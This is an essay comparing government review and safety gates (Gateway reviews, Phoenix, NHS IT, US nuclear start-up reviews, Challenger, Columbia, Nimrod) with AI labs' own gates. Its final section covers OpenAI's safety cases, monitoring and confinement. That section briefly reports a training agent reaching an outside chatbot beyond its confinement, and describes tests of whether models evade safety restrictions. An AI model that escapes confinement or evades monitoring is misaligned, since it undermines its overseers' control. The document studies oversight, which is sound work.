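The government then restricted spending on consultants, which reduced the system's dependence on them but left fewer experienced people to draw on. By January 2012 there were 39 active team leaders and 448 other active reviewers. Leaders were expected to serve at least twice a year, but in 2011 three served six times and three served seven times. Some departments told the National Audit Office that they kept seeing the same reviewers, and several said the pool lacked commercial skills.

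A repeat reviewer may remember earlier promises and notice when a project team has not kept them. But one person's blind spots can then affect many projects, and repeated contact can make the relationship too comfortable. These risks could be greater at AI labs, because few outsiders have the skills to evaluate the most advanced models.

### Secrecy and candour

The UK's identity card programme became the main legal test of whether the government could keep Gateway reviews secret. Reviewers had examined the programme in 2003 and 2004, while ministers were still planning it. After the Freedom of Information Act came into force in 2005, two people, one of them a member of Parliament, asked for information from the reviews. The Office of Government Commerce refused to release it.

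The office argued that the reviews depended on frank interviews. Officials might hide their doubts if they expected newspapers to report them, and reviewers might write blander reports or spend longer negotiating the wording. Short, informal reviews would then be less useful to the project owners they were meant to help. The office also argued that ministers needed private space to develop policy.

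The public's interest in a costly and controversial scheme that would affect most people in the country weighed in favour of disclosure. The reports could help the public and Parliament judge whether the plans were practical while there was still time to change them, and whether the Gateway process itself worked. Supporters of disclosure doubted that it would stop senior officials from cooperating, because those officials had a professional duty to be honest with reviewers.

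The Information Commissioner, who enforces the Act, ordered disclosure in 2006, and a tribunal upheld the order in 2007. In *Office of Government Commerce v Information Commissioner* (2008), the High Court set aside the tribunal's decision because the tribunal had relied on a parliamentary committee's opinion in a way that breached parliamentary privilege. The court sent the case to a new tribunal, which also ordered disclosure. The office published the reports in March 2009, more than five years after the first review and after Parliament had passed the law creating the cards.

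Gateway reviews continued after the case, with 143 reviews of high-risk projects in 2008-09, 137 Gateway reviews in 2010-11 and 129 in 2011-12. Disclosure therefore did not cause the process to collapse, but these figures cannot show whether interviewees became more guarded. Testing that would require comparing what people told reviewers with what they knew at the time.

In 2012 the National Audit Office reported that the same disagreement continued inside government. Some departments thought publishing major milestones would create useful pressure, while others feared that openness would prevent "full and frank discussions" between reviewers and project staff. Some senior project staff also worried about commercial harm and preferred publication after a delay. The auditors favoured regular public reporting on projects because it would make departments more accountable and expose those that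 did not comply with the system.

The government published its first annual report on major projects in 2013. The ratings in these reports tell outsiders that a project is in trouble, but they reveal much less than a full review, so officials can still speak privately. Outsiders cannot see which problem worried the reviewers, whether the evidence was strong or whether the owner followed the advice.

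Publishing the findings and the owner's response without the interview notes would give outsiders more to check while protecting individual witnesses, although colleagues in a small team might still guess who had raised a concern. Delaying publication would protect commercial or security information for longer, but outsiders would learn of a warning only after the approver had decided.

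## Projects where reviews warned, missed the problem or led to a halt

Auditors and parliamentary committees have published enough detail on a few government projects to trace reviewers' warnings to the people who could act on them. England continued with a new farm payments system after three red ratings. Canada launched a payroll system that one consulting firm had called ready and another had called risky. The UK government broke up a health service IT programme, but not until almost nine years after reviewers had rated part of it red.

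### England's Single Payment Scheme

In 2005 the European Union began replacing 11 farm subsidies with a single payment. Member states could start that year or the next, and could choose one of three ways to calculate each farmer's payment. England started in 2005 and chose a formula that mixed a farmer's past subsidies with a flat rate per hectare, with the flat rate growing each year. Only Germany made the same choice for 2005. MPs said in the *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-Ninth Report* that the government had picked the most complex option and the shortest possible timescale.

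The Rural Payments Agency, part of the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs, had to build a computer system, map the land and pay about 116,000 claimants while cutting 1,000 permanent jobs. The Office of Government Commerce carried out four Gateway reviews of the work between May 2004 and February 2006, according to the National Audit Office's *The Delays in Administering the 2005 Single Payment Scheme in England* (2006). The first three ended in red ratings.

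In May 2004 the reviewers called the situation critical, because ministers would not settle the policy until July, when the system would already be well into design and construction. In January 2005 they praised the programme's leadership but warned that it had no room for further changes. By June 2005 they thought the programme was "in considerable difficulties" and that the plan to start paying farmers in February 2006 "would require a very fair wind". They recommended working out fallback options to protect the payment deadlines and putting one person in charge of decisions.

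The agency's chief executive shared the reviewers' findings with the department, which told the Secretary of State and the farming minister about the red rating in June 2005. The department also told them that the agency was only 40% confident of starting payments in February and 75% confident of starting in March.

The agency acted on some of the reviewers' advice, but officials decided to carry on with the new system, and the department did not recommend switching to a fallback. The agency had already spent £8.4 million on a stopgap that adapted its old computers, and then shelved it. Officials also explored advance payments based on 2004 data, but the European Commission wanted a bank guarantee from every farmer. In October 2005 a new EU rule allowed partial payments, and by the end of January 2006 the agency had a system ready to make them. It did not use that system because full payments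 seemed to be on course. The fourth Gateway review, in February, gave an amber rating.

By the end of March 2006 the agency had paid out 15% of the money, against a target of 96%. The Secretary of State had replaced the chief executive two weeks earlier. The agency began making partial payments in May and had paid 95% by the end of June, just short of the share it needed to be sure of avoiding EU late-payment penalties. The National Audit Office estimated that the delays cost farmers £18 million to £22.5 million in interest and fees on extra borrowing. The department's accounts allowed for about £131 million in possible EU penalties for errors and weak controls. The National Audit Office's *Early review of the Common Agricultural Policy Delivery Programme* (2015) put ten years of such penalties on English farm payments at £642 million, a total that covers much more than the first year's problems.

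Germany used the same type of formula and also had computer and mapping problems, but it paid out 78% of the money as an advance in December 2005. Its officials had begun discussing advance payments with the Commission in 2004. German farmers had received all their money by the end of June 2006, although nobody had yet confirmed that the payments complied with EU rules when the British auditors reported that October.

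The English officials made their choice because the stopgap would have used the same faulty land data as the new system, and maintaining it would have taken specialists away from the main work. The reviewers had also helped to remove the alternatives. In late 2004 the Office of Government Commerce agreed to reduce the stopgap to a limited fallback. The January 2005 reviewers advised ruling out interim payments once the agency had assessed their impact, because the extra changes might endanger the deadline. Five months later, reviewers were worried that the programme had no finalised contingency plan.

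The reviewers were right to give red ratings, but they identified only some of the causes of the danger. They concentrated on leadership, IT and the contractor, and paid less attention to staff training and the agency's dealings with farmers. The agency also had far more land to map than it had planned for, with 2.1 million parcels instead of 1.7 million. After the missed deadline, a fifth Gateway team concluded that the computer system had worked well technically but that the working procedures around it were unfit for the job.

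After the red rating in June, ministers also received more optimistic reports from the agency. From October 2005 and through the winter, the chief executive sent them weekly updates, which the auditors found upbeat and short on objective measures. The agency could not tell how much work remained because, to save time, it had postponed the software that would have tracked each claim. The auditors recommended that the Office of Government Commerce specify when a project owner should tell ministers to consider stopping a critical project, and that it review how it handled repeated red ratings.

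An AI lab would often have an easier fallback than the agency did, because it can keep an earlier model in service while it works on the new one.

### Canada's Phoenix pay system

In 2009 the Canadian government set out to replace the 40-year-old system that paid its 290,000 employees. It planned to move the pay staff of 46 departments and agencies to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, and buy new software, which it called Phoenix. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) describes how the project reached its launch.

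In 2012 the contractor, IBM, estimated that Phoenix would cost $274 million to build and introduce, but the approved budget was $155 million. The three executives running the project at Public Services and Procurement Canada did not consider asking for more money. They worked with IBM to shrink the project, removing or postponing more than 100 important functions, including the processing of back pay. In June 2015 they cancelled a trial in one department because the software had major defects and a later trial would have delayed the launch.

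Two firms reviewed whether the government was ready, and they reached opposite conclusions within about two weeks of each other.

S.i. Systems, which the department had hired, completed its report on 27 January 2016. The company concluded that Phoenix could go live in two waves as planned, although it also raised significant concerns about security, future upgrades and the lack of tested contingency plans. The project's executives had authority over the reviewers, helped to write the interview questions and approved the list of interviewees. All the interviewees worked on the project, and none came from the departments that would have to use Phoenix. The review also took place before testing was complete, contrary to government guidance.

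The Treasury Board Secretariat, a central body outside the project, hired Gartner in December 2015 because departments were worried. On 11 February 2016, Gartner warned that Phoenix might not pay people accurately and on time. It recommended starting with a few departments whose pay was simple and running the old system in parallel as a backup.

The Secretariat passed Gartner's report to the department before the launch, but the executives did not consider its findings. On 18 February they told the Deputy Minister, the department's most senior official, that everything was ready, without mentioning the risks Gartner had identified. The Deputy Minister had no other source of information about the project. The department's internal auditors could have provided one, but they never carried out the four audits of Phoenix that the department had intended. Three weeks before the 18 February briefing,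 department officials had given similar assurances to more than 30 senior officials from across the government, even though 14 departments and agencies had just reported significant concerns. These officials could discuss the launch but had no power to stop it.

The executives in effect decided to go ahead themselves, though no document records the decision. The first 34 departments and agencies switched to Phoenix on 24 February, and the other 67 followed in April. In April 2017, about half of employees had a mistake in their pay. By June, the government had more than $520 million of pay errors to correct, counting both overpayments and underpayments.

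The Auditor General of Canada concluded that the executives had not understood the importance of the warnings, so they may not have concealed them deliberately. The effect on the Deputy Minister was the same, because everything he heard came through people who wanted to launch on time and within budget.

Gartner's advice also came only 13 days before the first wave, after the executives had argued that the government lacked the money and the pay staff to keep the old system running. Much earlier, by July 2015, the department knew that each adviser in Miramichi could handle about 150 employees' files, but its plan assumed 200 before Phoenix arrived and 400 afterwards. A review then could have recommended hiring more staff or keeping the old system for longer.

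The Auditor General recommended that the Treasury Board Secretariat carry out mandatory independent reviews at key decision points of government-wide IT projects and report the conclusions to the responsible deputy minister. The Secretariat agreed. A lab would repeat the weakness of the S.i. Systems review if it hired an outside evaluator but chose which of the lab's staff the evaluator could interview.

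### The National Programme for IT in the NHS

The UK government launched the National Programme for IT in 2002 to modernise how England's health service used information. Its most ambitious part was a set of detailed electronic care records. According to the National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011), the Department of Health awarded five ten-year contracts for these records in 2003-04, worth about £5 billion in total. The department aimed to have systems in all NHS trusts, and in family doctors' practices outside the South, by the end of 2007.

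In October 2002, before the department signed those contracts, reviewers gave the business case for the care records a red rating. They thought weak project management would make it "impossible to complete all of the necessary work within any reasonable timescale". A later team found that the programme had no formal way of getting advice from clinicians, although the benefits depended on clinicians accepting the system. In 2005 reviewers called delivery of the records "a major disappointment so far" and put the delay at about a year. Digital Health's *CfH publishes OGC Gateway Reviews* (2009) quotes these findings from 31 reviews that the government eventually released. Nine were rated red and most of the rest amber.

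Few people saw the review reports at the time. In Hansard's *NHS IT Programme*, the health minister John Hutton told Parliament that such reports were confidential and went directly to the senior responsible owner.

The department went ahead with the contracts and continued the programme through the later red ratings. It may have fixed some of the faults, but by the time the reports came out in 2009, the main records systems were up to four years late and two of the four main contractors had left.

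Prime Minister David Cameron ordered a review of the programme in May 2011, after a critical National Audit Office report, according to Public Finance's *Ministers put an end to NHS national IT programme*. The new Major Projects Authority carried out the review and concluded that the programme "has not and cannot deliver to its original intent". In September the government announced that it would speed up the programme's dismantling. Ministers refused to publish the full review.

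It is hard to say how much the reviewers influenced this decision. The National Audit Office called their findings a key factor, alongside its own work and that of the Public Accounts Committee. But a new government had also taken office in 2010, and *Dismantling the NHS National Programme for IT*, its announcement of the decision, stressed that the previous government had created the programme. The new ministers did not have to defend a choice of their own, and a similar report might have had less effect on the ministers who had started the programme.

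Much of the programme continued under separate management, including the unfinished care records contracts and the parts that worked, such as a national network, an email service and an archive for medical images. By September 2011 the government had spent £6.4 billion, about two thirds of it on the working parts. Two years later the department forecast a total cost of £9.8 billion, excluding some of the future costs of the records systems, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Dismantled National Programme for IT in NHS* (2013).

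The largest remaining contractor, CSC, had agreed to supply records systems to 220 trusts for £3.1 billion. The department now expected only 22 trusts to take CSC's new system, but still expected to pay about £2.2 billion under the contracts. CSC had performed poorly, but the department could not press its case hard because it had not provided as many trusts as it had promised. A halt at the first red rating, in late 2002, would have come before any of these contracts were signed.

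### Carbon capture, Universal Credit and High Speed 2

The government stopped another project at an earlier stage. The Department of Energy and Climate Change was running a competition to build the UK's first demonstration of carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide and buries it. The department withdrew from the competition after reviewers said they strongly doubted it could produce an acceptable result. The National Audit Office lists this among cases where closer scrutiny had an effect before a project needed Treasury approval. No plant came out of that competition, so nobody can observe whether it would have worked. A lab that cancelled a model on its reviewers' advice would face the same uncertainty.

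Reviewers paid unusually close attention to Universal Credit, which combines several welfare benefits into one payment. By 2012 a specialist from the Major Projects Authority was attending monthly meetings at the Department for Work and Pensions, and reviewers had investigated in detail how the department was using certain data in its design. The government still had to reset the programme in 2013. That September Richard Bacon, a member of the Public Accounts Committee, cited it as a sign that departments had not learned from the NHS programme. A reset can mean that reviewers overlooked a fault for too long, that they finally persuaded someone to deal with it, or both.

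In June 2015 the Major Projects Authority publicly rated High Speed 2, a new railway line from London, as amber/red, meaning that successful delivery was in doubt and the project needed urgent action. The project continued. Rail Technology Magazine's *HS2 delivery ‘in doubt’* (2015) reports that the Authority judged 112 major projects to be in danger of failing that year and 76 to be on course to succeed. A minister has little reason to single out one project when more than half of those assessed carry a warning.

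### Which link failed

The table shows whether the cases with the fullest records meet the three conditions for a catch. It lists the two Phoenix reviews separately and separates the early reviews of the NHS programme from the late ones.

| Case | Could reviewers have known? | Did they find the fault? | Did the approver act? | Link that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single Payment Scheme, 2004-06** | Yes, for the most part | Partly: they saw the risk to the deadline but paid less attention to training and farmers | Officials made some changes but did not use a fallback in time | Mainly not acted on |
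| **Phoenix, S.i. Systems review** | Yes | They listed serious concerns but declared the system ready | The executives launched on schedule | Not found, because the conclusion contradicted the findings |
| **Phoenix, Gartner review** | Yes | Yes | No, and the Deputy Minister never heard the warning | Not acted on |
| **NHS programme, reviews to 2005** | Yes, for the most part | Yes | The department signed the contracts and continued | Not acted on |
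| **NHS programme, 2011 review** | Yes | Yes | Yes, after £6.4 billion of spending | None, but the halt came late |
| **Carbon capture competition** | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

In the most common failure in the table, someone found the problem but nobody with enough power acted on it in time. In England, ministers knew about the red rating, but their officials advised them that the fallback was riskier. In Canada, the warning went no further than the executives responsible for the project. Letting reviewers report directly to the most senior decision-makers might have helped in Canada, but ministers in England already had the warning and needed a workable alternative.

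No case falls under "not knowable", partly because auditors look for documents showing that someone foresaw the problem, and a fault that nobody could have detected leaves no such documents. Hindsight also makes the warnings that came true stand out from those that did not. The faults in these IT projects also showed up fairly clearly in failed tests, missing functions and backlogs of work. Dangerous abilities in AI models are harder to spot, so a similar table for AI labs would probably have more entries under "not knowable".

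The table cannot show how often reviews fail, because failures attract far more investigation than successes. Of the 29 projects that left the UK's major projects portfolio in the year to March 2025, 14 reported meeting their objectives (NISTA, 2025). Reviewers may have helped some of those 14 by spotting faults that the owners then fixed, but people seldom investigate why a project went well.

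## Government reviews meant to catch danger

Governments also review projects for dangers that could kill people, and these reviews are a closer comparison for AI than reviews of cost and delivery. The US Department of Energy reviews a nuclear facility before it starts up. NASA reviewed each space shuttle before launch, and the UK Ministry of Defence required a written argument that its aircraft were safe.

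### Starting a US nuclear facility

A nuclear facility's safety documents develop alongside its design and must be complete by the last critical decision. Under the U.S. Department of Energy project order, that decision also depends on whether the facility is ready to operate. A readiness review checks whether the finished building and its staff match what the documents describe.

The Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2026) sets the current rules for facilities in the two higher hazard categories, where an accident could harm people well beyond the spot where it happened. These facilities may start, or restart after certain kinds of shutdown, only after a review and approval by the designated official.

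The contractor running the site gives notice about 90 days ahead and submits a plan for the review. If the plan leaves out any of the standard topics, the contractor must explain why, and a departmental safety official decides whether to approve it. The review normally takes three weeks. The team reads documents in the first week, interviews staff and watches them work on site in the second, and writes its report in the third. The team looks at training, emergency drills, fire protection and the controls that prevent an accidental nuclear chain reaction, among other things. It also checks whether the department's local staff know enough to supervise the contractor.

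The report must state whether the facility can start safely, and members who disagree can add a minority opinion. The contractor must resolve every "pre-start" finding before operations begin. Less urgent findings need only an approved plan to fix them. There is no overall score, so good work in one area cannot make up for a serious fault in another.

An earlier Department of Energy order described these reviews as independent confirmation of readiness, not "tools of line management to achieve readiness". Under this American approach, a team should have found and fixed its own faults before the reviewers arrive. NISTA, by contrast, tells British project teams that its reviewers are there to help them succeed.

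#### Who reviews and who approves

For a departmental review, the head of the department's local office chooses the team leader, who chooses the other members. The leader may not assess work for which they are directly responsible. The other members should avoid doing so "to the maximum extent possible", whereas the Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2024) barred them from it outright. The 2024 order also covered a third, lower hazard category. When the department held its own review, that review followed the contractor's or ran in parallel with it. The new order calls for one or the other, depending on what is starting. On the department's own sites, the main cases are:

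| What is starting | Who approves | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|
| A reactor, for the first time | The Secretary of Energy or a delegate | The department |
| A newly built nuclear facility without a reactor | The department's safety approval official or a delegate | The department |
| A facility that a department official shut down for safety reasons | The department's safety approval official or a delegate | The department |
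| A facility that has been shut for more than two years or has had a major modification | A senior official of the contractor | The contractor |

In the last case, the contractor both conducts the review and approves the restart. Its reviewers cannot assess work they are directly responsible for, and the department's safety official must agree to the review plan. But a major modification can introduce new dangers, and no outsider has to look for them before the restart. An AI lab would have a similar gap if outsiders reviewed each new model but the lab reviewed and approved its own upgrades.

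### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

According to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), the US government shielded its nuclear weapons plants from independent oversight during the Cold War, and workers, neighbours and the environment suffered serious harm. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a five-member federal body outside the Department of Energy, to oversee safety at the department's defence sites. The Board cannot order work to stop, but it can make recommendations that the Secretary of Energy must publicly accept or reject.

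The U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) sets out the steps:

1. The Board sends the Secretary a draft and allows 30 days for comments.
2. It then sends the final recommendation and publishes it.
3. Within 45 days of publication, the Secretary must accept or reject the recommendation, in whole or in part, and publish the response. The Board can allow up to 45 more days.
4. If the Secretary rejects any of it, the Board must reaffirm or revise the recommendation. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasons and send them to committees of Congress.
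5. For anything the Secretary accepts, the department must produce a plan within 90 days of the final decision and carry it out within another year, or explain the delay to Congress.

If the Board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, the President decides instead. Classified information stays secret throughout.

This rule addresses a weakness in Canada's Phoenix project, where executives received a consultant's warning and did not consider it. Under a rule like the Board's, the department's head would have had to answer the warning publicly. But a disputed recommendation can take more than half a year, so the rule suits lasting hazards better than a decision due next week.

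#### A laboratory that changed its design

The Board's clearest influence on a plan came through Congress's control of funding. The department wanted to build a new nuclear laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where earthquakes are a hazard. Congress limited the project's 2009 funding to $50.2 million until both the Board and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency building the laboratory, certified that the Board's concerns about earthquakes and safety systems had been resolved.

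The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Chemistry and Metallurgy Research Replacement Facility Project* (2009) reports that the designers had not properly assessed how the building would behave in an earthquake. The project team agreed, and proposed extending a floor, changing the roof and stiffening the soil under the foundation. The team had also planned to rely on the building to contain radioactive material after an earthquake, without working ventilation. The Board thought this would not protect nearby workers, and the team agreed to design ventilation that would keep running.

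Project staff had also suggested lowering the earthquake standard for some safety equipment because it might not survive the shaking. The Board objected. New studies then lowered the estimate of ground motion by about 25 to 40%, and an independent evaluation found that the equipment could very probably meet the proper standard. The Board had suggested the studies itself, which makes the lower estimate less suspicious than it would normally be just before a gate.

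The Board certified the design in September 2009, relying partly on the agency's promises about the final design, and said it would reopen any issue if the agency broke them. The government deferred construction in 2012 because of cost and because it had interim alternatives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapon “Pit” Production Options for Congress*. As a result, nobody learned whether the building would have been safe. Even so, a reviewer with no veto of its own got a dangerous design changed before construction, with the help of a legislature that controlled the money.

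#### A recommendation the department rejected

In June 2019 the Board recommended better protection at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where the department handles tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. The Board feared a serious accident could give many people fatal doses or acute radiation sickness. It asked for immediate precautions, lasting safety controls and a check on whether the site could respond to such an accident.

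The Department of Energy rejected all three parts in September 2019. Its *Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final Decision and Supporting Reasoning* argued that the Board was relying on worst-case calculations rather than the doses workers would actually receive, and that most of the requested work was finished or under way. The site had reduced the amount of tritium in its buildings, and the department planned to replace an ageing facility. But the department had promised a new radiation dose model in 2011, and eight years later it still had not approved the safety analysis based on it.

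In December the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2019) reaffirmed the recommendation, noting that officials had not disputed its technical analysis. The Board's chairman voted against the reaffirmation letter (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, *RFBA by Board Member Roberson to send Recommendation 2019-2 Reaffirmation Letter*, 2019). The department issued its final rejection in January 2020, almost seven months after the recommendation. Savannah River Site Watch, a campaign group, said the department had never rejected one of the Board's recommendations before.

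The rule required the department to put its reasons on record, but it could not force anyone to settle the technical dispute. The Board later asked for yearly reports on safety improvements at the site, and the department missed the one due in April 2026.

#### Losing access

The department can also weaken the Board by withholding information, although the law entitles the Board to "prompt and unfettered access". In a July 2026 letter to Congress, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) reported the worst access problems in its history. The department had explicitly refused eight requests in six months. The requests were for documents including schedules for hazardous nuclear experiments in Nevada and the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas. Officials replied that some of the material was internal or preliminary,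 and that some was beyond the Board's remit. The Board also said it had been unable to review the testers that protect nuclear explosives at Pantex from stray electricity.

Accepting a recommendation had not guaranteed action either. The department had accepted a 2020 recommendation on its nuclear safety requirements, but the work it promised was overdue, and the Secretary had not answered the Board's letter asking about the delay. In November, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the Board still lacked full access to the Nevada site.

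The Board also has only one member left, according to the Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB plans to remain active safety monitor, it stresses in DOE letter*. The activist website nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026) reports that this leaves the Board without the quorum it needs to make formal recommendations. If so, the Board cannot trigger the Secretary's legal duty to respond.

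### Accidents after a safety review

Accident inquiries can provide a detailed account of who knew about a danger and where that information stopped being passed on. However, they examine only gates that failed, so, like the reports on failed IT projects, they cannot show how often gates work. A safe flight also does not prove that the review before it was sound, since several shuttles had returned with damaged seals before Challenger was lost.

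#### Challenger, 1986

NASA's flight readiness review had four levels. Contractors certified their own parts of the shuttle, managers at NASA's centres reviewed their work, and the shuttle programme manager and then a senior headquarters official reviewed the whole. Challenger passed the final review on 15 January 1986. If a new problem came up before launch, managers were supposed to report it up the same chain.

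On the evening of 27 January, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that the rockets' rubber seals might not work in the cold. The company advised NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. Marshall's managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The Marshall managers treated the matter as settled and told neither the programme manager nor the headquarters official about the dispute. A seal failed the next morning, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

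The presidential commission on the accident, led by William Rogers, concluded in 1986 that the top officials would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts. In 1985 Marshall had placed a formal constraint on launches because of seal damage, then waived it for six flights in a row before the accident. The top two levels of the review did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

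Better analysis would also have strengthened the engineers' case. They concentrated on flights with damaged seals, some of which had launched in warm weather. The pattern was much clearer when the commission included the undamaged flights. Seals had shown signs of heat damage on only four of 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or above, but on every colder launch. Nobody invited a safety specialist to the call, and Thiokol's engineers felt they had to prove the launch unsafe, when the review was supposed to establish that it was safe.

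NASA redesigned the joint under the oversight of outside experts and created a headquarters safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator. Shuttles did not fly again until September 1988.

#### Columbia, 2003

In October 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off a shuttle's fuel tank during launch and hit one of the boosters. The readiness review for the next flight accepted the argument that foam did not threaten the shuttle, because earlier flights had lost foam and returned safely. Managers asked for a study of the cause but let its deadline slip until after Columbia's launch.

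Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, and foam struck its left wing about 82 seconds later. Engineers wanted military satellites or telescopes to take pictures of the wing, but mission managers did not pursue them. As before Challenger, the engineers had to show there was a danger before they could get evidence that might have revealed it. Hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry on 1 February, and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven.

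The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report traced the decisions partly to how NASA had divided responsibility. The shuttle programme was responsible for its schedule and budget, but also controlled the technical requirements and could waive them. The original design rules did not allow the tank to shed foam that could damage the shuttle. Enforcing those rules would have delayed flights when managers were trying to finish a major stage of the International Space Station by February 2004. Safety staff depended on the programme for much of their funding, which made it harder for them to challenge it.

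The investigators therefore wanted a separate technical authority that "should have no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost". It would control the technical requirements, decide on every waiver, determine which events counted as warning signs and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly. The authority would have more power than an adviser because the programme could no longer waive safety rules itself.

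NASA gave its engineers and safety staff a line of authority separate from the programme's, though not exactly as the investigators had proposed. In June 2006, at the readiness review for the second flight after the accident, the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching because of another foam hazard. Unlike the officials who launched Challenger, the administrator, Michael Griffin, knew about the objections when he decided. He approved the launch, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight returned safely, though that does not settle whether he was right.

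#### Nimrod, 2006

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Escaped fuel had most likely touched a very hot air duct near a fuel tank. The design flaws behind the fire had existed for decades.

The gate in this case was the Ministry of Defence's acceptance of the Nimrod's safety case, a type of argument that AI labs have also begun to write. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, prepared it for the ministry's Nimrod team between 2001 and 2005. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that competent work on the safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the crash.

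Nimrods had been flying for more than 30 years, and the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" and treated the safety case as paperwork to complete. BAE presented its work as finished in 2004, although it had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and it did not tell the ministry how many remained. The ministry's team had given the task to a fairly junior person with too little supervision.

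QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser, so its approval implied that an outsider had checked the safety case. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had never clarified its role, had sent a poorly briefed representative to a crucial meeting, and had approved BAE's work without reading the reports. The ministry might have been better off with no adviser, because it would then have known that nobody independent had checked the hazards.

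In 2010 the ministry created the Military Aviation Authority, a safety regulator separate from the people who buy and operate military aircraft. Haddon-Cave also recommended shorter safety cases, written with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft and focused on the main risks.

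## The gates that AI labs and lawmakers have set

AI labs have set most of their own gates, and the people who decide whether a model passes nearly always work for the lab. Lawmakers in California and the European Union have also required labs to publish plans and assess risks, but neither makes a lab get a regulator's permission before it trains or releases a model.

### OpenAI

#### Starting or continuing a training run

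OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 cover the reinforcement learning of frontier models, which follows pretraining. OpenAI wants the documents for each run to develop into full safety cases. It calls this an aspiration, because complex new behaviour emerges as models become more capable, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the steps:

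1. The training team writes the safety case. It must cover how training shapes the model's behaviour, how the lab confines the model and how it monitors it.
2. Someone else at the company writes a "dissent report" that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate view of the risk. The training team must respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
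4. During the run, a high-priority alert that nobody acknowledges in time pauses the training automatically. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI must start its plan for pausing every affected run.

Under OpenAI's guidelines, the training team has to make the case for safety, and a leader who finds it unconvincing can stop the run without proving that it is dangerous. Before the Challenger launch, by contrast, Thiokol's engineers felt they had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

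Giving several people a veto should also make action more likely. In the illustrative model of a gate, the approver acts on a finding half the time. If three people could each stop the plan and decided independently, the chance that at least one would act would be 0.875, and the chance of a catch would rise from 0.21 to about 0.37. But OpenAI's leaders work for the same company, read the same safety case and face the same pressure to finish the run, so the real gain is probably smaller. Adding vetoes would also stop more safe runs.

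The board's safety committee can read the safety case, and auditors must get enough access to check whether it is sound. OpenAI is also supposed to keep tamper-proof records of what its AI agents do in training, testing and internal use. Auditors could compare those records with the training team's account, and so depend less on the people they are checking. The guidelines also make a run's leaders answerable for its safety case in their performance reviews. OpenAI was still introducing these rules when it published them, and expected to revise them within weeks.

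A gate during a run is useful only if someone can stop the run quickly. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave staff 30 minutes after a highest-priority alert to establish that it was a false alarm. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

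On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI can now use a central control to cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, but this doesn't shorten the time people take to give the order, which was the slow part in September. The automatic pause might not have helped either, because someone had already responded to the alert.

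#### From research to staff use to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides the rest of a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, it and its safeguards must pass a safety review. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or delay the release. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company relies on different safeguards at each stage.

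During research, OpenAI relies mainly on confinement and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out, so that staff can find gaps in the confinement.

Internal deployment removes much of that protection. Once employees use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and computing infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before allowing it, the company tests whether the model tries to get around safety restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests replay records of earlier coding work to see how the new model would have behaved. OpenAI also applies the filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that public users will face.

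Before release, OpenAI runs more tests, including automated attacks on the safeguards, and publishes the results. It also reviews the alerts from internal use. Outside organisations also test its most capable models.

The gate before internal deployment also covers models that OpenAI never releases. But outsiders test a model only before release, when it may already have had access to the company's code for weeks. The embedded assessments OpenAI began in November could bring outsiders in earlier. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will examine how well the models are aligned and whether the safeguards and monitoring work. OpenAI has agreed protocols with them on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, but it still decides whether a model moves to the next stage.

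#### Capability thresholds

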